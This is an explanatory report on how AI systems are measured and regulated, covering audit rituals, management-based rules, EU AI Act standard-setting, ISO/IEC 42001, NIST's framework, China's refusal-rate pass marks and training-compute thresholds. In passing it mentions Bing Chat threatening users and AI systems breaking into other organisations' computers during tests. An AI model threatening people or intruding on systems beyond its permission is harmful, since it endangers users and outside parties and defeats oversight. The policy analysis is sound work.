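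The Corps then fought with another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, over which of them should build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive based the choice on the balance of benefits between flood control and irrigation, but each agency calculated benefits in its own way and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open political dispute lasted more than a decade. Because of it, officials became convinced that they needed uniform methods, and they increasingly recruited academic economists to apply them.

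OpenAI and AISI had a much milder version of this problem when their tests of Astra's behaviour gave opposite results. Common methods should make such disagreements easier to resolve, but they will not show which situations matter most.

According to Porter, strict reliance on rules is a sign that a profession is weak. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone are often misleading and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement. They largely lost to regulators, who wanted standard categories, and had to set up their own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything to them. AI evaluators are in a similar position because their field is young, they disagree about methods, and many work for the companies whose models they test.

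The numbers may still be right. Porter accepts that social scientists had good scientific reasons for using statistics, as well as political ones. But if people demand numbers out of distrust, they will do so even when no one has a good way to measure what worries them.

In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power of the London School of Economics describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can rarely examine everything an organisation does, so they tend to examine its internal controls and the records those controls produce. The organisation learns to keep good records. A clean report can then reassure everyone even if the work itself is no better, which is why Power calls audits "rituals of verification".

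An AI company could easily go through a ritual of this sort by giving outside evaluators a week with a model, publishing a long report of benchmark scores, and releasing the model on the planned date whatever the scores were. The French institute's advice to evaluators is a good protection against this, because a test is probably for show if no result would change anyone's decision.

### Three kinds of rule

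A government that wants to make companies safer has more to choose from than numerical limits and official judgement. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide rules into three kinds, according to the stage of a firm's work that they target:

- **Technology-based rules** prescribe equipment or steps. A factory might have to install a particular filter.
- **Performance-based rules** set a result, such as a maximum level of a chemical in the air that workers breathe, and leave the firm to decide how to achieve it.
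- **Management-based rules** make the firm study its own risks and plan how to control them. Some also require it to carry out the plan and keep records for inspectors.

Food safety shows why governments use the third kind. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them, and set a limit for each point. The plant must also monitor those limits and decide what to do when it exceeds one. It chooses the limits itself, but inspectors can read the plan and the records, take their own samples, and find the plant in violation. An AI company's safety framework is similar in that the company chooses both the cut-offs and the safeguards, but there is no inspector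 unless a law provides one.

For Coglianese and Lazer, the choice of rule depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the harm and on how similar the firms are, both to one another and over time:

| | Firms are similar and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology changes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm is cheap to measure** | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
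| **Harm is expensive to measure** | Technology rules | Management rules |

Most general-purpose AI seems to belong in the bottom right corner. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for a single set of design standards or even uniform performance tests. They prefer management rules, which they compare to a leash that lets a dog explore while someone holds the other end. They make an exception for AI with a narrow use, such as a car's AI-assisted braking system, which can reasonably be tested in the same way as any other brakes.

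When a harm is hard to measure directly, the table still allows a government to use a performance rule if it has an easily measured proxy that follows the harm closely. For example, a government can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector on every chimney. Supporters of AI metrics hope to find a similar proxy. But a model's training compute or test score does not predict the harm it will do as reliably as fuel predicts carbon dioxide, a relation fixed by chemistry.

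The weakness of management rules is that a firm can write a good plan and ignore it. Massachusetts allowed this in its law on toxic chemicals, which required large users to make plans for reducing them but not to follow the plans or show them to the public. Still, there is some evidence that such rules work. *Are management-based regulations effective?* examines about 31,000 American manufacturing plants during a period when 14 states adopted such rules for toxic chemicals, and finds a measurable improvement in environmental performance. The study relied on figures for the chemicals that plants released. So even when a rule sets no numerical limit, researchers need numbers to find out whether it works.

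### The case for measuring AI in public

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known recent argument for basing AI policy on evidence. It began in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at severe risks from the largest AI models, and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do. The report recommends a "trust but verify" approach. The state should use companies' expertise, because they know the most about their models. But it should also protect whistleblowers, make it safer for outsiders to test models, collect reports of harm, and require companies to publish information.

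The report bases much of its argument on history. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on smoking, and oil companies had internal research on climate change that the public did not see. The report uses these cases to explain why a government should have some way to check what an industry says about its own risks. It does not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

Bommasani and colleagues think governments can act before harm occurs. They count simulations, forecasts and comparisons with other industries as evidence, and point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause great damage. They call the current state of AI testing "nascent and ad hoc". They describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the metric as well as change the threshold's value.

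Taylor wrote in August 2026, after a summer in which companies disclosed that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. He thinks AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to check it, a gap he calls "verification asymmetry". He wants CAISI to publish standard tests alongside the government's classified ones, starting with biodefence, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material.

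Taylor also wants to change when testing happens. Chip makers measure a silicon wafer at each production step, because a test at the end shows only that the wafer has failed, when it is too late to fix the faulty step. Most AI testing still happens at the end. Taylor regrets that the team he helped assemble in 2023 had neither the money nor the access to work inside AI companies, and he asks Congress to pay for teams that can.

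Taylor's proposal does not require a new regulator. Federal agencies could refuse to buy an AI system unless the seller showed what the tests had checked, how, and with how much uncertainty. NIST has checked encryption products against a federal standard since 1995, and Taylor credits that programme with creating a market for trustworthy encryption products. He now runs an AI company, so he may have a commercial interest in how the government buys AI, but the NIST programme is a real precedent.

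The usual objection to publishing a test is that it helps people evade it. Taylor answers that the algorithms that protect government systems are public too, and that people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an encryption algorithm's security depends on a secret key, so the algorithm can be public, while many AI tests have to keep their questions secret so that models aren't trained on them. A government could publish its methods and scoring rules and keep the questions private, which would give outsiders much of what Taylor wants.

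### Whether to wait for evidence

Newsom and several members of Congress from California had opposed SB 1047 partly because it dealt with dangers that nobody had yet observed. The same year, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that a government should have strong evidence of a risk before it commits to a far-reaching policy. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that waits for evidence may delay the rules that would produce it.

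The existing evidence is lopsided for several reasons. Companies choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to study than others. Researchers can readily spot a language model that makes openly hateful statements about a group, and developers can train it to stop, but the model may still associate that group with unflattering words in ways that are harder to detect. A good record also proves little about the risk of rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

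Casper and colleagues also distrust some of the people who ask for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades saying that the science was too uncertain to justify action. Five of *A Path*'s 17 authors had undisclosed ties to businesses that AI regulation might affect. A note added to the article in October 2024 said only that several authors had unlisted affiliations. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it does not show that the argument in *A Path* is wrong.

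Casper and colleagues base their own proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which covers what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which covers how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals that would produce evidence, including registering advanced models with the government, reporting serious incidents and having outsiders assess the risks. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully met nine of these goals and the United States only one, by having a government AI institute.

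The California report came out four months later and agrees with much of this. Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote *A Path*, had leading roles in it. It recommends policies that generate evidence, and it defines evidence broadly enough that "evidence-based" policy doesn't have to wait for victims. But the two sides still differ on emphasis. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues reply that any estimate of future marginal risk will be partly speculative, so a government that insists on one could wait a long time.

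The *International AI Safety Report*, which the California report quotes, warns that measures adopted early, on limited evidence, may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary. Casper and colleagues answer that their 15 goals are mostly paperwork and that the largest developers have already promised to do the most burdensome parts. Their answer is persuasive for registration, which is cheap and easy to reverse, but less so for independent risk assessments, which take skilled people and time, and which a small company may never have promised. A government could exempt small companies, but it would need a way to decide which ones are small. Casper and colleagues suggest using training compute or cost. They admit that both can be poor proxies for risk, but think that a mistake in a process rule would usually create only some unnecessary paperwork.

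### When a number is good enough

How accurate a measure needs to be depends on how the government uses it. Suppose a government tests 100 models, five of which are dangerous, and the test flags 80% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. It would flag four dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, and miss one dangerous model.

Suppose a test flags 23 models, only four of which are dangerous, and misses another dangerous model. If a flag leads only to a closer examination, the government examines 19 harmless models to catch four dangerous ones, which may well be worthwhile. If a flag leads to a ban, the government keeps 19 harmless models off the market. If every unflagged model receives a certificate of safety, the government certifies a dangerous one. The test may be good enough for the first use but not for the other two, so a government can use a rough measure to decide which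 models to examine long before it has one that can justify a ban or a certificate.

For the more serious uses of a metric, there should be evidence that it tracks the harm, and someone should be responsible for checking that it still does as models change. People outside the company need enough access to repeat the test on the model the public will use. The rule should specify the test conditions, how to treat uncertainty and who has the burden of proof, or companies will not get the legal certainty they hoped for. A government that cannot meet these conditions can still require companies to study and control their risks, or leave decisions to the judgement of officials, who must publish their reasons.

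## How standards are written and given legal force

Legislators seldom write test conditions into a law. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but gives no figure for any of them. High-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies that sell such software need to know what "appropriate" means before a regulator can fine them. The EU has left most of that definition to technical committees.

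### Drafting by committee

At ISO and IEC, a new AI standard usually begins with a proposal to SC 42, their joint committee on AI. The national bodies vote on whether to take it up, and several of them must promise to send experts. A working group then writes drafts and must answer the comments that national bodies send in. When the text has settled, the draft goes to a wider vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against.

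Before that vote the committee tries to reach consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on important points from any important group. Nobody has a formal veto, but a determined group can delay a text for a long time. Vaguer wording is often the easiest way to end the dispute. If half of a working group wants testers to use at least 1,000 cases and the other half thinks 200 is enough, they can probably all accept "a sufficient number of cases", but that wording gives testers no minimum to meet.

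CEN and CENELEC work in much the same way. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write European AI standards. After its working groups finish a draft, the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, every national body has to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The two organisations can also adopt an ISO or IEC standard unchanged, which saves years if the text suits European law.

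In October 2025, when the AI drafts were already late, CEN and CENELEC allowed JTC 21 to skip the final vote on drafts that had passed the earlier vote. They also gave the slowest drafts to small groups of experts. This saves time but leaves fewer chances to object.

### From request to presumption of conformity

Most standards have no legal force when a committee publishes them. The EU has its own way of adding it, which goes back to 1985, when it began to put only "essential requirements" into its product laws and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission described the current version in February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

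1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request that lists the subjects and sets deadlines.
2. The standards bodies write the drafts. Commission officials may attend the meetings, but they have no vote.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and its own request.
4. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
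5. From then on, companies that follow the standard benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means that the authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers.

Seven Commission officials were registered as observers in JTC 21 at the time of the reply. They explain the law to the experts and warn them about passages the Commission would reject. They do not help write the standards, and the Commission says it cannot dictate the technical content. Its main power is to refuse the reference in step 4.

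In step 3, the Commission checks standards against criteria it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, so the wording "a sufficient number of cases" would fail. Its tests should be reproducible and show in an objectively verifiable way whether a product meets the law. Its requirements should concern the product and its design, not the skills or resources of the company that makes it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the criteria to all the AI drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

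The presumption determines who has the burden of proof. If a company follows a standard cited in the Official Journal, an authority that thinks its product breaks the law has to show why. Companies may ignore the standard, but then they must show by other means that they comply. Following the standards matters more for systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, because a provider that fully applies the relevant standards can carry out the conformity assessment itself, while one that doesn't must generally bring in an outside body.

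If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard falls short of the law, it can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver something inadequate, the AI Act lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do this for the AI Act, although the standards were already late. It preferred to help JTC 21 finish and perhaps to issue guidance in the meantime, which is quicker to write but carries no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider if the finished standards turned out to be inadequate.

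### Making "appropriate accuracy" testable

JTC 21 has a draft standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. A hypothetical company that sells hiring software shows what such a standard has to settle.

The company tests its software on 1,000 old job applications. Experienced recruiters judged 100 of the applicants suitable. The software picks 150 people for interview, 80 of whom are suitable. It makes 90 mistakes, because it picks 70 unsuitable people and misses 20 suitable ones. It is therefore right about 91% of the applications, which is only slightly better than the 90% that a program would get right by rejecting everybody.

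Two other metrics show the difference. Recall is the share of suitable applicants that the software finds, which is 80% for the company's product and zero for the program that rejects everybody. Precision is the share of the software's picks who are suitable, which is 53% for the company's product. Suitable applicants care most about recall, since low recall means the software turns many of them away. An employer with little time for interviews may care more about precision. A standard that required only high "accuracy" would let the company choose whichever metric made its product look best.

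The standard also has to account for sampling error. The recall figure is based on only 100 suitable applicants, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 71% to 87%, and a minimum of 75% would fall inside that interval.

To test robustness, the company could resubmit the same applications with typos, in another file format or with the sections reordered, and count how often the decision changes. A standard would have to state which edits to test and how many changed decisions are too many.

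Clauses for hiring software might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Phrase in the law | What the standard must settle | A testable clause |
|---|---|---|
| "Accuracy" | Which metric to use | Report recall and precision, overall and for men and women separately |
| "Appropriate level" | How good is good enough | Set a minimum recall before the test and justify it; the whole 95% interval must lie above it |
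| "Robustness" | Which changes the system must cope with | Resubmit 500 applications in a new format; no more than 2% of the decisions may change |
| Performance over the system's lifetime | When to test again | Repeat both tests after every update and at least twice a year |

The second clause lets the company set the minimum, and a real standard may well have to do the same. Article 15 covers exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery as well as hiring, so no single figure would make sense for all of them. A committee can more easily agree on how to choose, test and report a level than on the level itself. The Act helps a little by requiring companies to state their accuracy figures and metrics in the instructions for use, where buyers can see them.

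But someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable for software to miss a quarter of the suitable applicants, which is not a statistical question. In the letter opening an inquiry into the AI standards, the European Ombudsman noted that CEN and CENELEC would have to make broader discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

### The missing standards

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

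The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, so companies faced requirements such as "appropriate" accuracy without the standards meant to explain them. In 2026 the EU postponed the duties with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which cites the late standards as one reason. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and exam scoring, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, they begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

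Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later date does not change. The committees writing the standards did need more time, though, and the new law's weakness is that it does not speed up their work. The Commission originally proposed to start the duties only after it had confirmed that standards or other help were available, with the present dates as a backstop. The final law has only fixed dates, so the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

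On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, meaning the procedures by which a provider designs, tests and monitors its AI. The other standards were still in development in late October, so a company can get the presumption of conformity for its procedures but not yet for the accuracy of its product. The quality management standard probably came first because companies in many industries have used such standards for decades.

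The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra. It points their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses technology companies of writing the rules for their own products. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 participants in JTC 21. By its count, more than half worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society. The Commission, by contrast, cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

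The two counts may be compatible, because a freelance consultant could be an "independent" in the survey and a corporate participant in the campaigners' count. The survey's results may also depend on who chose to answer. Outsiders cannot resolve the difference because there is no public list of members. Even the Commission cannot look up whom the experts work for, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed them.

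The Commission argues that it is reasonable for industry to play a large part in writing the standards, because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards. Other interests have some influence. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on risk management and quality management. The EU pays both organisations to take part in standards work. But its average grant to the trade unions, €366,000 a year, has to cover standards in every field, and a large AI company could spend that much on one or two experts.

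Secrecy is a separate problem from balance. The European Commission wrote in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle for the standards bodies and part of their code of conduct. Under the same code, participants who pass on unminuted information from a meeting are not to reveal the identity or employer of others without their consent. CEN and CENELEC also keep their working documents private.

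The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission reads the 2024 judgment narrowly. It says that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the judgment therefore does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. It also says that releasing these would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

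The campaigners took their complaint to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho. After the Commission replied, she wrote to its president in April 2026 to arrange a meeting. In the letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the committee and what it had done to include more groups. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more open. She pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

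On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make sure that the organisations writing the AI standards work more transparently (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An ombudsman can only recommend, so the Commission may refuse. Her argument is stronger than the Commission's, at least on the list of participants. Under the Commission's reading, the public can see a standard only after the experts have finished drafting it and made the choices that affect people's rights. The public comment period helps, but it does not show who argued for which clause.

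### The plan for faster standards

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation on standard-setting in every field, to replace the 2012 regulation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Companies could sometimes rely on interim results or on technical specifications from outside the official system. Other standards organisations could contribute when the need was urgent or very specialised.

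The proposal would also strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, add rules on transparency, and give everyone free access to standards that support EU law. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal.

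A four-year average would not have kept the AI Act on schedule. Four years from the May 2023 request is May 2027, nine months after the duties were originally due to start. EN 18286 took about three years and five months, already faster than the target. The AI standards were late mainly because the Commission allowed less than two years to write them, on a new subject, and requested them before the law was final. The interim results and outside specifications could therefore matter more for AI than the shorter average. They could also weaken the other half of the proposal, since trade unions and consumer groups have little say in documents that other organisations write.

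### Certifying the company: ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can show customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 without waiting for the European standards. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023 as a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs its work with AI. The organisation must adopt a policy, assign clear responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on individuals and society, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

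Independent auditors issue the certificates, not ISO. An auditor examines the organisation's procedures and records, and usually returns every year. Suppose the hiring company sets a minimum recall of 75%, runs its test, and records what it did about the result. The auditor can check all of this, but a competitor that set its minimum at 50% and kept equally good records could also get a certificate. The certificate therefore shows an employer that both companies have a system for managing AI, but not which product is better.

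ISO/IEC 42001 works like the management-based rules that Coglianese and Lazer describe. It suits a bank and a chatbot developer equally well, and it does not go out of date when models solve a benchmark. It also has the weakness that Power saw in audits.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve as the standard for Article 17 of the AI Act, which would have saved JTC 21 from writing EN 18286. It decided that the standard was unsuitable because its purpose and definition of "risk" differ from the Act's. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will meet its own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. If the hiring software wrongly rejects 20 suitable people, the company may lose nothing because they never find out, but the harm to them still counts under the Act.

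### NIST's voluntary route

The United States has no general AI law for standards to support. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers where the organisation uses AI and whom it could affect, "measure" covers tests and metrics, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results. The framework has no pass mark, and each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. The TEVV-Athlon draft likewise leaves organisations to build their own assessments.

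NIST has also tried to speed up the standards committees. In 2025 it began to write "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with public comments and then offers to standards bodies. The first subjects were testing and the documentation of models and datasets. A committee that starts with a full text can skip some of its slowest early work, and people who cannot afford to attend years of meetings can comment on the zero draft. The committee can still rewrite the draft, and the later voting stages take as long as before.

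A legislature can give a voluntary NIST framework legal force without any action by NIST. The AI law that took effect in Texas in January 2026 gives a company a defence if it discovers a violation through its own review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. This defence is weaker than the European presumption because the company has to raise and prove it. It may also be hard to apply, because NIST wrote the profile as advice and a court would have to decide whether a company "substantially" followed suggestions that leave most choices open.

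### China's pass marks

China has done what the European committees find so hard and put numbers into its standard. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, issued a technical document called TC260-003 on the security of generative AI services. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed it and took effect on 1 November 2025. It too sets numerical pass and refusal rates. The figures below are those of TC260-003:

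| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Required result | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Answers to questions that cover 31 security risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 |

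For the second test, the provider must build its own set of at least 2,000 questions and draw the sample from it at random. People, keyword filters and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) each check the answers, and the service must reach 90% on each check. The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and invasions of privacy, but the first group listed is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. A good score therefore partly measures how well a chatbot obeys Chinese censorship.

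A chatbot that refused every question would pass the third test but fail the fourth, which uses questions it should answer. These include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

The T in "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, so companies do not have to follow it, but in practice it is hard to avoid. Rules in force since August 2023 require generative AI services that could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under TC260-003, providers should assess themselves against its requirements, or hire someone else to do it, and submit the report when they register. The authorities then decide whether to register the service, so good scores do not guarantee registration. The standard carries no presumption of conformity like the one in Europe, but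 a provider that fails its tests is unlikely to be able to launch legally.

The pass marks are clear but less strict than they look, partly because the provider compares them with the observed rate and ignores the uncertainty. If exactly 900 of 1,000 answers are acceptable, the service passes, although the 95% Wilson interval runs from 88.0% to 91.7%. A service with a true rate of 89% has about a 17% chance of passing the human check, and a better chance if it can retry with new samples. The provider also writes the questions, so it can make them easy while still covering every risk. However, TC260-003 recommends refreshing the questions at least once a month, which makes it less likely that a model has already learned the answers.

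The pass mark also treats all unacceptable answers alike. A service would score 90% whether its 100 failures were mild insults or recipes for poison gas. For rare and severe dangers, a rule that tolerates one failure in ten questions would be far too loose. The Chinese authorities mainly use these numbers to keep the everyday output of public chatbots within the law, and the numbers suit that purpose.

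### Whether standards work

Experts spend years developing standards, but little is known about their effects. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report that NIST commissioned, found very little research on whether standards in general achieve their goals, and most of it describes particular cases. For new technologies such as AI, Lane calls the evidence "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason for the lack of research is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal.

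Lane, an economist at New York University, proposes studying standards the way researchers study medicines or anti-poverty programmes. A standard's writers would first set out how they expect the experts' time to lead to a published text, then to its adoption, and finally to a result such as fewer errors. Evaluators would then ask what would have happened without the standard, which economists call the counterfactual.

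One of Lane's examples is software that combines a patient's medical records from different hospitals and insurers. Suppose a group of hospitals adopts a standard for such software, and the share of records that end up with the wrong patient falls from 8% to 5%. It would be tempting to credit the standard with all three percentage points. But if the share also fell from 7% to 6% at hospitals that did not adopt it, perhaps because all the software improved, one of those points would probably have come anyway. The estimated effect is then two points:

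(8 − 5) − (7 − 6) = 2

Economists call this method "difference in differences". It assumes that the two groups would have improved equally without the standard, which may be false. When adoption is voluntary, the hospitals that adopt a standard may already take the most care with their records and might have improved faster without it.

Lane points out several other difficulties. Evaluators may not know who has adopted a standard. They can count purchases, downloads and citations or survey companies, but a company can buy a standard and never read it. A product may follow several standards, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped. A standard that works in hospitals may not work in banks. A standard can also do harm, for example when a government uses it to keep out foreign products. The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates or Chinese registrations is therefore a poor measure of success,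 because it measures participation by organisations rather than effects on the public.

The best comparable evidence is still the study of toxic chemicals at American manufacturing plants, which gives some reason to hope that standards for managing AI can help too. But those plants had to report their chemical releases, whereas companies that use hiring software do not report how many suitable applicants it rejects.

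Lane advises evaluators to start collecting data before a standard takes effect. In Europe, they could compare systems whose duties begin in December 2027, such as hiring software, with those whose duties begin in August 2028, such as medical devices. The comparison would be rough because these systems have little in common and some companies will follow the standards early. It would also need figures from before the first date, so someone would have to start counting wrongly rejected applicants in 2027 at the latest.

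## Thresholds on training compute

The EU's legislators left standards committees to define "appropriate" accuracy, but they set a threshold for training compute in the AI Act itself. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer takes on extra duties. California and New York have similar rules with a threshold of 10²⁶. Neither threshold limits how much compute a developer may use.

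Governments had good reasons to start with training compute. Developers know the figure roughly before training begins, and they can hardly hide a very large run, because the chips are scarce and need a lot of electricity. Compute was also a fair guide to a model's ability. Researchers had found "scaling laws" for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. With more compute and data, the model's errors shrank at a steady rate, and developers could forecast the result. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that only a few rich companies could afford the largest runs, so a rule based on compute did not apply to users or small firms.

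### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the compute for pretraining with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is approximately how many operations the computer does per parameter for each token. It does one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to correct the model.

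Suppose three developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens, which Caputo gives as roughly the amount behind leading models in early 2025:

| Parameters | Operations | Above the EU line (10²⁵)? | Above the US states' line (10²⁶)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

With this much data, a model crosses the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the US threshold at about 1.1 trillion. *N* should include only the parameters that the model uses for each token, which in many models are a small share of the total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion per token would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds.

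The developer can check the estimate against the computing capacity of its chips. If 10,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the training run averages 40% of that speed for 90 days, the total is about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. To reach 10²⁶ in the same time, the developer would need about 32,000 chips. An authority that can demand the developer's records can do both calculations. Outsiders usually have to guess, because leading developers seldom publish the figures.

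### The European presumption

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has high impact capabilities.

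The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Unless the provider shows that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, it must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

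Caputo expected the compute threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the EU AI Office has limited staff and needs a simple way to decide which models to examine. He also asked which models count as general-purpose, and whether even GPT-2 or GPT-3 would. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use another compute figure, 10²³ operations, as a rough guide to which models count. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly three times that figure.

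The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make the number out of date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave low priority to the criteria for judging systemic risk by other means. The Commission does not appear to have changed the number since.

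### California's SB 53

The US threshold comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and set a second threshold for data centres at 10²⁰ operations per second. Both applied only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definitions. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, but states kept the 10²⁶ threshold.

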